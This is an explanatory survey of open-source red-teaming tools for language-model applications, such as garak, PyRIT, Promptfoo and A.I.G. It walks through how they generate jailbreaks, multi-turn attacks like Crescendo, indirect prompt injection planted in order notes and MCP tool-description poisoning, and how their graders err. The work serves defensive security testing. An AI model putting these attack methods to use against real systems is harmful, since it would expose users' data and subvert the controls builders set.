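# Open-source red-teaming tools for language model applications: how they are built, used and governed after commercial acquisition

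## What a red-teaming tool is, and which ones are in use

Red-teaming tools for language model applications are programs that send hostile inputs to a chatbot, assistant or AI agent and check whether it misbehaves. Companies run them before a release, and often again after each change, to find failures before customers or attackers do. Most widely used ones are open source, so anyone can read, run and modify the code. Several belong to companies that also build or sell AI: NVIDIA, Microsoft, Tencent and now OpenAI, which agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, the tool with the largest following on the code-hosting site GitHub.

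The term *red teaming* came into computer security from warfare. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. Red teamers have the permission of the system's owner, which separates them from attackers who use the same techniques. The system they attack is called the *target*.

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant that can look up orders. The shop rents a language model from a developer, writes standing instructions for it (the *system prompt*) about tone, refunds and subjects to avoid, and connects it to a function that takes an order number and returns the buyer's name, address and purchases. Even if the model refuses to write malware or insult anyone, the assistant can still give one customer another customer's address. When someone types an order number that is not theirs, the model passes it to the function,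 which returns the record without checking who asked, and the model shares the details. The model's safety training doesn't prevent this, because looking up orders is the job the shop gave it. The fault is a missing check in the shop's own code. Security engineers call this broken object-level authorisation, and Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, the documentation for a tool named DeepTeam, lists it among more than 50 ready-made kinds of failure to test for.

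Other failures depend on rules that only the application's builder has. Giskard, a company that makes a testing library of the same name, gives the example of a retail bank's support agent that must not give investment advice. Explaining index funds may be a failure for that agent, though it would be fine for a general-purpose model. Derczynski and colleagues conclude from cases like this that an attack can exist only where there is a *policy*, an explicit account of what the builder intended. Somebody therefore has to write the policy down before testing, because no tool's default settings include rules such as a shop's refund limit.

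Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or instructions forbid, for instance by asking it to play a character without rules. *Prompt injection* is input that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its builder's. The attacker can type those instructions into the chat (direct prompt injection) or put them in something the application reads, such as a document, a web page or the result of a tool call (indirect prompt injection).

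At the shop, an attacker could carry out an indirect injection just by placing an order and writing an instruction in the free-text delivery note. The instruction stays there until the assistant retrieves the order, perhaps weeks later, in a conversation with an employee whose account has far more access than a customer's. Testing the rented model alone could not find this attack, because the model has no orders to retrieve. For this reason, *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at the bank Capital One, discusses indirect injection twice, first with attacks through prompts and again with attacks on the infrastructure around a model.

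The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" are used loosely. The 2024 paper by Derczynski and colleagues classifies "Do Anything Now", a well-known family of role-play prompts, as prompt injection, while *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, NVIDIA's current documentation for the same software, classifies it as a jailbreak. Two tools' figures for "prompt injection" may therefore cover different attacks, so any comparison should start by checking what each tool includes under that term.

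### The loop the tools share

All the dedicated red-teaming tools run the same loop, in which they generate an adversarial input, send it to the target, grade the answer and report the result.

For the shop, a tester might start with an *attack generator* for unauthorised access to data, which produces a few dozen ways of asking for somebody else's order. A *strategy* can then change how each request reaches the assistant, by translating it, re-encoding it or spreading it over several turns of conversation. Each request the tool sends is called a *probe*. A *grader* decides whether the answer counts as a failure, either by a fixed rule, such as checking whether the reply contains the address from a planted test order, or by asking a language model. The report then gives the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that the grader counted as successful, usually broken down by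 kind of failure.

DeepTeam's introductory example takes about a dozen lines of code. The user writes a function that takes a piece of text and returns the application's answer, then picks a vulnerability (racial bias) and an attack (prompt injection). DeepTeam generates the attack, passes it through the function, has a model grade the answer 0 or 1, and reports the proportion of 1s. That proportion is a passing rate, so higher is better, unlike an attack success rate.

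garak prints its results as fractions. A line ending in 840/840 means that all 840 answers were acceptable. The totals run high because garak asks for five answers to every prompt by default, a sensible precaution with systems whose output varies from one run to the next. It also writes a "hit log" containing only the exchanges that failed, and for the engineer who has to repair something, that file is probably more use than the percentage.

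Purpura and colleagues describe some versions of the loop in which the attack generator receives the grader's verdict, revises the attack and tries again over several rounds.

The tools can test many kinds of target. garak accepts anything from a bare model to a full application with filters and tools around it, and Derczynski and colleagues point out that the target need not contain a language model, as long as it answers text with text. Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the documentation for the Python Risk Identification Tool, describes connections over ordinary web requests and through an automated browser that operates the application's own pages. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* record a connector for Slack bots. With this range of targets, users have to decide which one to test, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. Testing the shop's rented model is different from testing the shop's chat window,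 and only a test of the chat window can reveal the missing authorisation check.

The tools have the same parts but use different names for them. Two of garak's names can mislead newcomers, because its "generator" is the system under test and its "probe" is a module that may send thousands of requests.

| Part | Promptfoo | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the system under test | target or provider | generator | target |
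| Attack generator: the source of adversarial inputs for one kind of failure | plugin | probe | dataset of seed prompts |
| Strategy: a way of delivering or transforming an input | strategy | buff | converter; attack, for whole conversations |
| Grader: the judge of the answer | grader | detector | scorer |

The rows match only roughly. A garak buff rewords or re-encodes a prompt, but several of garak's jailbreak probes include their own delivery method, so garak does not separate what to ask for from how to ask as cleanly as Promptfoo does. DeepTeam uses a fourth vocabulary, in which a "vulnerability" is the kind of failure, an "attack" is the strategy and a "metric" is the grader.

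### Where red-teaming tools stop

A capability benchmark uses the same fixed set of questions for every model so that people can compare scores. Derczynski and colleagues argue that this format becomes less useful over time in security, because attackers look for new routes while defenders tune their systems against the known ones, so scores rise without much gain in protection. Red-teaming tools, which are meant to produce new inputs for each target, only partly avoid this problem. garak's collection, for example, includes prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a published research dataset, and a tool that sends every target the same prompts will become outdated just as a benchmark does.

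Two well-known projects are borderline cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) presents Inspect as a framework for evaluating language models. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, which the OECD's catalogue entry, *Inspect*, describes as covering coding, reasoning, knowledge and similar subjects. A team can write attack tests in Inspect, but attacking applications is not its main purpose. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, is a benchmark that measures how well prompt injections, and defences against them, work on agents.

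Runtime filters, or *guardrails*, inspect live traffic and block what looks dangerous, which a red-teaming tool does not do. The two are often packaged together. DeepTeam, for example, includes seven guards for production use alongside its attacks. A filter can also be part of the target, so that the scan tests the filter and the model together. If the shop's assistant passes with the filter switched on, the shop has learned little about how the model would handle an attack that the filter missed.

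Code scanners read a program's source without running it. Promptfoo offers one as a separate function, which reviews proposed code changes for security problems related to language models. A scanner of this kind might well be the quicker way to find the shop's missing check, since the fault is visible in the lookup function without a conversation. It would help less with the bank, because the code doesn't show whether a model will drift into investment advice after ten friendly turns.

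Red-teaming tools assist human red teamers and are not presented as replacements for them. When Microsoft released PyRIT, it said the toolkit was "not a replacement for manual red teaming", as quoted by SecurityWeek, and described its purpose as automating tedious tasks and showing experts where to investigate further. Purpura and colleagues cite a 2024 study that supports this view, in which human panels found multi-turn attacks well beyond the capabilities of the automated methods tested. They add that automated multi-turn methods have appeared since, so the result is a poor guide to what tools can do now. Human testers are also expensive, and crowd workers tend to rely on templates and write the same prompt many times with small changes. PyRIT now has a command-line scanner for repeatable runs and a browser interface for testing by hand.

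### Where the tools came from

Tools for automating attacks on AI are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line tool for attacking conventional machine-learning models such as image classifiers. Attacks on language models needed different software because they depend mostly on wording, and at first little was available. Derczynski and colleagues describe red teamers who relied on academic researchers to publish their code and who picked up techniques from Twitter and Discord.

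Leon Derczynski created garak. Its code repository dates from 10 May 2023, according to the index Ecosyste.ms, and the release list in piwheels' *garak* begins with version 0.9 on 12 June of that year. The project later moved to NVIDIA, where Derczynski works. Garak was modelled on two standard network security tools: Nmap, which sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses the responses, and Metasploit, a shared library to which contributors add working exploits as they discover them. PyRIT started inside Microsoft in 2022 as a set of scripts, and Microsoft (2024) published it in February 2024 for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. Ian Webster, a software engineer, began Promptfoo in 2023 as a way to compare prompts and models. Red teaming was added later, and ordinary quality testing is still half of what the tool does.

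The number of available attacks has kept growing. Tencent's *Time for an AI Health Check* (2025), which announced the company's own tool, put the number of research papers on jailbreaks at more than 700 by July 2025. Derczynski and colleagues adapted code from some such papers for garak and found that it seldom runs against models other than those used in the original research. Much of the value of red-teaming tools comes from adapting this code to work with other models.

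### The main open-source tools in late 2026

Most of the figures below come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a directory that took them from GitHub on 9 November 2026. For garak and PyRIT the table gives the newer versions available in early December from PyPI, the standard repository for Python packages. The licences differ in what they let a company do with the code.

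| Tool | Owner or maintainer | Licence | Latest release | GitHub stars | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (25 Oct 2026) | 27,000 | Evaluating and red teaming applications, including automatically on each code change |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.18.0 (available 5 Dec 2026) | 10,000 | Scanning a model or application for a broad range of weaknesses |
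| A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard) | Tencent | Apache 2.0 | 4.6.9 (5 Nov 2026) | 7,400 | Red teaming agents and scanning the tools and infrastructure they rely on |
| Giskard | Giskard | Apache 2.0 | giskard-agents 1.0.6 (25 Oct 2026) | 5,900 | Testing agents for quality and security |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.2.1 (available 4 Dec 2026) | 4,800 | Scripted, multi-turn attacks by a security team |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 0.3.288 (7 Nov 2026) | 3,200 | General evaluation of models and agents |
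| DeepTeam | Confident AI | Apache 2.0 | 1.0.9 (12 Nov 2025) | 3,100 | Red teaming applications and agents from Python |
| FuzzyAI | CyberArk | Apache 2.0 | none published | 1,600 | Automated search for jailbreaks in model interfaces |
| promptmap | Utku Sen | GPL 3.0 | none published | 1,300 | Prompt-injection scan of a single custom application |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | 0.1.35 (27 Oct 2025) | 1,000 | Benchmarking prompt-injection attacks and defences on agents |

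Release dates don't always show how actively a tool is being developed. The UK AI Security Institute released eight versions of Inspect between 17 and 26 September 2026. DeepTeam had gone almost a year without a GitHub release at the time of the count, but its developers had changed the code as recently as 23 October. FuzzyAI and promptmap look less active. FuzzyAI was last changed on 6 February 2026 and promptmap on 1 December 2025. Neither can contain attacks published after its last change unless users add them.

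A.I.G has the broadest scope of the ten tools. Tencent lists a jailbreak test, an agent scan, and scanners for known vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure and for the add-ons that give agents new abilities. This makes A.I.G partly a red-teaming tool and partly a code and infrastructure scanner. Its web interface has no authentication, and Agent Security Index advises against exposing it to the public internet.

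GitHub stars deserve less weight than they usually get, because a star is a bookmark that takes one click to add and is rarely removed. Promptfoo had 5,756 stars in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and nearly five times as many twenty months later. Those stars are for the whole project, and many may come from developers who use it only to compare prompts. Giskard built version 3 from scratch, but its repository's total still includes people who starred the earlier software.

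Download counts can rank the same tools quite differently than stars do. Inspect has about an eighth of Promptfoo's stars, yet pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page recorded about 3.7 million downloads in 30 days. Download counts are also flawed, because they include automated systems that fetch a new copy for every test run, and one busy team can account for thousands. Neither count measures how many real failures a tool finds. Agent Security Index had published no test results for any of the tools when it compiled its list.

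## How the tools generate attacks

A red-teaming tool can find only the failures that its attacks provoke, and the leading tools get their attacks in different ways. garak has a library of prewritten attacks. PyRIT provides components that an operator uses to script attacks. Promptfoo uses a language model to write attacks tailored to a description of the application.

All three tools can test for the same failure at the shop. Suppose the tester creates two customer accounts, A and B, and gives B an order with an invented street name in the delivery address. The tool then messages the assistant from A's account. If the street name appears in a reply, the assistant has revealed details of another customer's order.

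### garak: a library of attacks

The current version of garak has more than 190 probes, the components that generate attacks, according to NVIDIA. Its modules group probes by the kind of weakness they test for. Each probe is written in Python, and many just send a list of prompts in order. A controlling program called the *harness* loads the probes the tester chose, or all active probes if the tester chose none. It sends their prompts to the target through a connector, which garak calls a generator, and runs each probe's matching detectors on the replies.

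Buffs can turn each prompt into one or more variants before it is sent, for example by lowercasing it or translating it into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to fuzzing, an older security technique in which testers feed a program altered inputs to see what breaks.

To scan the shop, the tester describes its chat service in a short configuration file and starts garak. The tool checks whether well-known role-play jailbreaks work on the assistant, and whether the assistant follows encoded instructions or recites its system prompt. It won't request B's order, because the people who wrote its modules knew nothing about the shop. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that garak does not deal with insufficient access controls.

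The tester can fill the gap by writing a module that contains a few dozen ways of asking for B's order and specifies a detector that searches each reply for the street name. The buffs work on these prompts as on any others, and the same test can run before every release, but the tester still has to think of the prompts.

garak also has modules that write prompts themselves. The one that Derczynski and colleagues describe in most detail, *atkgen*, uses a small language model as the attacker. They started from conversations, published by Anthropic, in which people had tried to make an assistant misbehave. A detector picked out the conversations in which they had succeeded. The team cut these into pairs, each consisting of a message from the assistant and the human's next message, and trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on the pairs. The resulting model reads the target's last reply and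 writes the kind of message that a successful red teamer sent at that point.

A version that tries to provoke toxic language succeeded with all seven models tested, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. The samples were small. The paper lists ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in another, with five exchanges in each, so the difference between GPT-4 (2.9%) and GPT-3.5 (1.0%) amounts to one or two replies.

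Anthropic's conversations were also out of date, because developers had already used them to train models to avoid those failures. So garak saves conversations from its own scans in which the attack succeeded, and the user can retrain the attacking model on them. They are stored on the user's machine. To use atkgen to try to extract B's order, the tester would first need conversations in which an assistant revealed someone's order, which a shop that has never noticed such a leak won't have.

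### PyRIT: parts for an operator to assemble

Microsoft compares the components of PyRIT to Lego bricks. *Datasets* hold seed prompts and jailbreak templates. *Converters* change a prompt, for instance by translating or rephrasing it, turning it into a Word document or laying it over an image. An operator can combine several converters. *Scorers* are PyRIT's graders. An *attack*, called an orchestrator in older descriptions of PyRIT, runs the whole procedure. *Memory* stores the conversations and scores in a database and supplies earlier messages when a target needs them to continue a conversation.

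*Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), posted on a Microsoft blog in April, reports that PyRIT has at least 53 datasets, 70 converters and six attack strategies. The post warns that PyRIT supplies only building blocks, so users have to build the pipeline themselves.

For B's order, an operator would work roughly as follows:

1. State the objective in a sentence: obtain the delivery address on B's order while logged in as A.
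2. Connect the shop's chat service as the target.
3. Write a small dataset of seed prompts that ask for the order.
4. Choose converters, such as one that translates the prompts into Spanish.
5. Write a scorer that returns "true" if the invented street name appears in the reply.
6. Choose an attack. A single-turn attack sends each seed prompt on its own, while an adaptive attack needs only the objective and writes its own messages.

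The operator makes every choice in PyRIT. This makes the tool flexible, but two competent people could test the same assistant with it and get quite different results. If the operator picks the wrong scorer, many of the verdicts will also be wrong, even though the report looks orderly.

### How an adaptive attacker works

Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* explains PyRIT's simplest adaptive attack, which uses a second language model, the *adversarial model*, to hold a conversation with the target. It works in a loop:

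1. The adversarial model receives the objective, with standing instructions on how to pursue it, and writes an opening message.
2. PyRIT applies any converters and sends the message to the target.
3. The scorer checks whether the target's reply meets the objective.
4. If it does, the attack stops and PyRIT records a success.
5. If it doesn't, the adversarial model reads the reply and writes the next message.
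6. If the conversation reaches the turn limit without success, the attack stops and PyRIT records a failure.

At the shop, the adversarial model might open with a question about A's own delivery, mention a relative who has also ordered something, and only then bring up B's order. If the assistant answers that it can discuss only the customer's own purchases, the adversarial model can adapt its next message to that answer, which a fixed list of prompts can't do.

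The default limit is ten turns, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*. If the scorer is a language model, a full conversation of *N* turns needs *N* calls each to the target, the adversarial model and the scorer. That makes 3*N* calls, or 30 for one objective at the default limit. A single fixed prompt graded by text search needs one call. The operator can score only the last turn, which cuts the total to 2*N* + 1, or 21, but then the attack cannot stop early.

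A successful attack proves that the target can fail, but reaching the ten-turn limit shows only that one adversarial model didn't break the target in that many turns. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a tutorial from the security consultancy NVISO, cites research in which a tree-search attack needed 16.2 tries on average to break GPT-4o. Some of those breaks must have come after the tenth try, so a limit of ten would have missed them.

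*Crescendo*, another adaptive attack, starts with innocent questions and escalates a little at each turn. According to *Securing the AI Agent*, Tencent's technical report on A.I.G (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Crescendo responds to a refusal by rewinding to an earlier point in the conversation and trying another continuation, up to a set number of times. Rewinding works only where the tool controls the conversation history. In an ordinary chat window, which has no undo, the attacker would have to start again.

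*Tree of Attacks with Pruning* writes several candidate messages, scores them, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. *Best-of-n* sends many copies of a request with shuffled words, random capitals and stray characters, without planning a conversation. It counts the first copy that the target doesn't refuse as a success.

The adversarial model must be able to write attacks without refusing. Microsoft recommends one without content moderation, and Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable the accounts of users who generate harmful test cases. The target's provider can also block attacks. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for Cohere's model because Cohere's service rejected atkgen's messages as too toxic. A polite request to see somebody's order is less likely to trigger such filters than a request for weapons instructions.

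### Promptfoo: attacks written from a description

Promptfoo starts from a text field called *purpose*, in which the tester describes the application in ordinary language. Promptfoo's sample purpose, for a healthcare assistant, lists the assistant's features, the records it can access and those it must not, its types of user, its security measures and sample identifiers such as patient numbers. The model that writes the attacks and the model that grades the answers both use the tester's description. If the tester leaves the field empty, Promptfoo tries to infer the purpose from the application's prompt, which it can't do if the tester has supplied only a connection to the running application.

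For the shop, the tester would write that the user is logged in as customer A, may see only A's orders, and that order numbers have a certain format. The tester would then choose plugins, such as `bola`, which tests for unauthorised access to records, and `policy`, which takes a rule in the tester's own words. One of the sample rules in Promptfoo's documentation fits the shop: "Do not disclose another customer's order, ticket, or profile data."

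Each plugin produces five tests by default. Because the model receives the purpose, the tests can mention the shop's products, use order numbers in the right format and include plausible reasons for asking. Strategies then add further versions of these tests. The default settings keep the original tests and apply two jailbreak strategies. One chains several published techniques, and the other uses a record of all earlier attempts to select the types of attack that have worked on this target.

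The tester can also define *contexts*, such as a logged-in customer and an administrator, each with its own tests and grading. The number of tests is therefore roughly

plugins × tests per plugin × versions of each test × contexts × languages.

Two plugins with five tests each, in three versions, two contexts and one language, give 60 tests (2 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 1). The number of probes can be much higher, because an adaptive strategy may send many for one test. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes the same kind of loop as PyRIT's, which ends when it finds a vulnerability or reaches the attempt limit. By default, a service on Promptfoo's servers writes the attacks.

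NVISO's tutorial applies this design to a problem much like the shop's. Its demonstration chatbot had tools for checking the weather, retrieving company documents and sending email. One user had permission only to check the weather, but no code enforced this. The application only told the model what each user was allowed to do. In a first run with three access-control plugins, the chatbot passed 93.33% of the tests. NVISO's consultant then read the answers and found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. In a second run with an iterative jailbreak strategy, the rate fell to 73.3%.

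Those percentages fit fifteen tests per run, the default for three plugins. If that is how many were run, the chatbot failed two tests in the first run and four in the second. Those failures are enough to prove that the permissions don't hold, but too few to show how much the strategy helped, since the target's answers vary from run to run.

Promptfoo generates some attacks from scratch, but several of its plugins send prompts from published research datasets, much as a garak module would, and some of its strategies only re-encode text.

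### Testing agents and their tools

An assistant that can look up orders is a simple *agent*, a language model that acts through tools. Testing an agent means checking what it does as well as what it writes. Hostile text can also reach the agent through its tools, and the tools themselves can have faults.

#### Access control

Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends three plugins for testing permissions. `bola` tests whether one user can access another's data, such as user B's order. `bfla` tests whether a user can trigger functions reserved for others, such as approving a refund when only staff may do so. `rbac` tests whether the agent respects the roles it has been given.

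The guide describes three levels of testing. A black-box test uses the agent as a customer would. A component test calls one step of it directly, such as the step that selects a tool. A trace-based test records the agent's internal steps during an attack, which can reveal faults that a black-box test misses. If a filter removes B's address from the final reply, the black-box test passes, but the trace still shows that the assistant fetched the record. To fix the fault, the guide recommends checking permissions in ordinary code and treating every tool the model can call as if it were open to the public.

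A.I.G's agent scan also works through conversation. Yang and colleagues designed it to send few messages, because hosted agents cost money and limit the rate of requests. The scan first identifies what the agent can do. Four workers then attack in parallel, one each for data leaks, misuse of tools, indirect injection and authorisation. If the agent lacks the ability that an attack needs, the worker sends at most one light probe. Otherwise, it starts with plain requests and moves on to disguises and jailbreaks only after a refusal. Once it has confirmed one finding of a given type, it stops looking for others of that type.

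At the shop, a plain request for B's order might succeed at once, and the worker would move on. The report would show that the fault exists and how many exchanges the scan used, but not how many other requests would have worked. A team that blocks only the wording in the report could easily leave the fault in place.

Yang and colleagues rate authorisation failures as the hardest of the four to prove, because the tester must know whose data has appeared. The invented street name solves that problem at the shop. A.I.G uses a similar method to test whether an agent will fetch web addresses it shouldn't. The tester puts a distinctive string, called a *canary token*, on a page they control, and the scan reports a failure only if the string appears in the agent's reply.

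#### Instructions planted in data

To test indirect prompt injection, a tool has to put an instruction where the agent will read it. PyRIT can do this with two targets: a place that stores content and the agent that later reads it. At the shop, the script would place an order as an ordinary customer, put an instruction in the delivery note, then open the assistant under a test employee's account and ask about that order.

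A.I.G puts a pretend document containing the instruction into a single chat message and checks whether the reply contains a harmless marker word. This needs no access to the shop's order system. However, the text arrives in the user's message instead of as the result of a lookup, so the test doesn't cover the route a real attacker would use.

AgentDojo provides whole simulated workplaces for this kind of test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its four environments: an office with email, calendar and file storage, a bank, a travel-booking service and a Slack workspace. Each contains three things besides the agent's tools:

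- *User tasks* are legitimate requests, such as summarising unread email and forwarding the summary.
- *Injection tasks* are the attacker's goals, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server.
- *Injection points* are marked places in emails, files and similar content where the benchmark inserts the attacker's text.

A test case in AgentDojo pairs one user task with one injection task. The agent works on the user task, encounters the planted text, and either carries out the attacker's goal or doesn't. A short program then inspects the simulated world to see, for example, whether the email went out or the money moved, so no language model has to judge the answer. AgentDojo can also give the agent an injection task as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do it even then, its failure to do it under attack isn't evidence that it is secure.

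In a version for the shop, the user task would be to report an order's status, the injection task would be to email B's address to an outsider, and the injection point would be the delivery note. The check would examine the outbox.

The UK AI Security Institute's documentation for a version of *AgentDojo* that runs in Inspect lists three measures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. *Utility under attack* is the share it completes with injections present. *Security* is how well it avoids carrying out the attacker's goals. A benchmark has to measure usefulness as well as security because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. *AutoDojo* (2026), which presents a benchmark for defences against injection, cites an example from another benchmark, AgentDyn. A defence called CaMeL held attack success to zero for every model tested, but the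 agents it protected completed none of their legitimate tasks.

*AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and acknowledged that its first attacks were fairly simple. By mid-2026 the number of combinations had passed 900, but researchers had begun to find the tasks too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) calculated that an AgentDojo task takes three steps on average. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that attackers can succeed on existing benchmarks with fixed templates, because the attacks don't have to adapt to what the tools return. It also argues that tests should examine all of the agent's actions, not only the end result. An agent that tried to send B's address but failed because of a typing error would pass a check like AgentDojo's.

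#### Tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server sends the agent the name, description and expected inputs of each tool it offers. The model treats these descriptions as trustworthy, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. Security researchers call this *tool poisoning*. The server can also have ordinary software bugs.

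A.I.G scans such servers in two ways. If the tester has the source code, a language model works out what the project does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings to remove false alarms. It follows written descriptions of ten types of flaw rather than fixed search patterns. Much of each description covers what not to report because, according to Yang and colleagues, such reviewers err mainly by reporting too much.

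If the tester has only a running server, A.I.G lists its tools, picks out the dangerous ones, calls them with test inputs and examines the results. Only the server's response counts as evidence, because the scanner itself wrote any attack in the input. If the shop had put its order lookup on an MCP server, a tester could call the function directly with A's login and B's order number. This would reveal the missing check without having to persuade a model, and would be the easiest way to test for the shop's fault apart from reading the code.

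The scanner can also be attacked, because the code or tool results its model reads may contain instructions to ignore a flaw or end the scan early. A.I.G instructs the model to treat everything it reads as data, and its software prevents the model from opening files outside the project under review.

PyRIT is less complete for testing agents. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, judges its multi-turn attacks strong but finds gaps in how it tracks an agent's state and analyses the agent's behaviour over long periods.

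### How the designs compare

| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High for fixed prompts, lower for adaptive modules | High for fixed prompts, lower for adaptive attacks | High if the tester keeps the generated tests, otherwise low |
| Main cost | Thousands of requests to the target | The operator's time, plus a second model for adaptive attacks | Model calls to write attacks and grade answers |
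| New attacks | Arrive when someone adds a module | Arrive when someone adds or scripts one | New wording whenever it generates tests, new methods when someone adds a strategy |
| Fit to one application | Poor until the tester writes a module | As good as the operator's script | Good if the purpose is accurate |

Even fixed prompts get different answers from run to run. Researchers can reduce the variation by setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did so for 13 models on AgentDojo. A company testing a live assistant would want to use the settings its customers get, so it has to repeat its tests instead. Adaptive conversations are harder to repeat. A tester can replay the attacker's saved messages, but the later ones were written in response to answers the target may not give again.

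The time and money a test takes depend more on the attack than on the tool. Yang and colleagues point out that rule-based changes to a prompt, such as a cipher, are free and give the same result every time, unlike changes made by a language model. Two sample runs in Microsoft's documentation, each limited to two turns, took about 16 and 55 seconds. At that pace, hundreds of objectives with ten turns each would take hours if run one after another. *AutoDojo* tested only two models on AgentDyn because of the expense.

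The cost of the operator's time is harder to estimate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts tools that people configure, such as garak and PyRIT, with an agent that takes objectives in ordinary language and runs the tests itself.

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo overlap more in how they generate new attacks than their designs suggest. All three include Tree of Attacks. PyRIT and Promptfoo both have Crescendo, and garak and Promptfoo both have GOAT, another multi-turn method. A.I.G also has Tree of Attacks and Crescendo. Running a second tool may therefore add less variety than its list of attacks implies. Adaptive attackers produce new wording, but they follow methods that people wrote, so a person usually has to add any new kind of attack.

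Promptfoo has a clear initial advantage when testing a single application, because the tester's description of the application lets the first run ask for B's order without anyone writing a prompt. But if the tester omits that the assistant also serves employees, Promptfoo may never generate an attack on their access. The grader uses the same description, so it may also pass an answer that should have failed.

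## How answers are graded and what the scores mean

Different graders can give the same answers very different scores. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, sent 900 jailbreak attempts to one model and had eight language models grade the replies. The model's measured compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. A tool's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its grader works and how often it is wrong.

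### Three kinds of grader

*String-matching* graders search an answer for fixed words or patterns. They cost almost nothing to run and always return the same result for the same text. One example is the search for B's invented street name. A match is strong evidence of a leak, because the assistant is unlikely to produce that name by chance. But the search would pass a reply that listed everything B had bought and left out the address.

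Other rules look for signs of refusal. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule in Giskard that treated the word "unethical" as a refusal, and so passed an answer in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content.

*Trained classifiers* are models fine-tuned on answers labelled harmful or harmless. Two common ones are Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They handle varied wording but cover only the kinds of harm in their training data. A polite message containing B's address would probably pass, because nothing in it is violent or hateful and the classifier has no information about who is logged in. Classifiers also raise false alarms. People who checked automated verdicts for *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks,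 found that Llama Guard had marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

*Language-model judges* are general-purpose models that receive the answer and written grading instructions, called a rubric. A judge can apply the shop's own rules, which the other two kinds can't do unless someone programs or trains them to. But it can also misapply its instructions. Brokman and colleagues describe an attack that asked for two replies, one normal and one unrestricted. The target refused in the first and gave the forbidden advice in the second. The judge's reasoning identified the advice but concluded that any refusal made the whole answer safe. At the shop, such a judge might pass a reply that declined to discuss other customers' orders and then gave B's address.

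Judges also mark acceptable answers as failures. One of Giskard's judges failed a plain refusal to help with hacking because another model in the tool had invented a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems.

### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu were the first to measure such errors across several tools. In the second half of 2024 they tested garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, a Meta test suite that focuses on insecure and malicious code. They ran about 5,000 adversarial prompts on four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Command R and Mistral Small. They labelled 1,045 answers by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. They left out every answer where it was debatable whether the attack had succeeded, so the graders were tested only on clear cases and would probably have done worse on ordinary ones.

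The paper expresses grader errors as a margin of error on the attack success rate. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest value among the four models.

| Tool | Kind of attack | Prompts | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
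| PyRIT | Jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 8.9–15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 16.9–22.7% |
| Giskard | Jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 9.1–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreaks | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

garak's worst margin, 26.4%, corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. For CyberSecEval's code tests, the margin exceeded the success rate on every model, so those rates carry almost no information.

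The table omits margins below 1% because they can't be right as printed. These include every margin for garak's gradient-based attacks. The paper gives PyRIT's jailbreak grader a margin of 0.01% on one model, but the researchers labelled only 120 answers of that kind, and a single mistake among 120 is 0.8%. The omitted margins are probably fractions printed as percentages. The paper ranks PyRIT's graders as the most reliable, but half of PyRIT's margins have this problem, so the ranking is uncertain.

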